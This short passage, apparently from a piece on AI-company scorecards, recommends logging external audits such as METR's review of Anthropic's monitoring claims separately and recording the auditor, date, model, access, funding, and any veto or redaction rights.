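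It is safest for a scorecard to record practice audits separately from a developer's coverage. METR's review doesn't add to what Anthropic has disclosed, but a reader deciding whether to trust the company's claims about monitoring needs to know what METR concluded. Each entry should give the auditor's name, the date, the model, what the auditor saw, who paid, whether the company could veto or redact the findings, and whether it removed any important evidence. The entry should also note any of these terms that the company hasn't disclosed.
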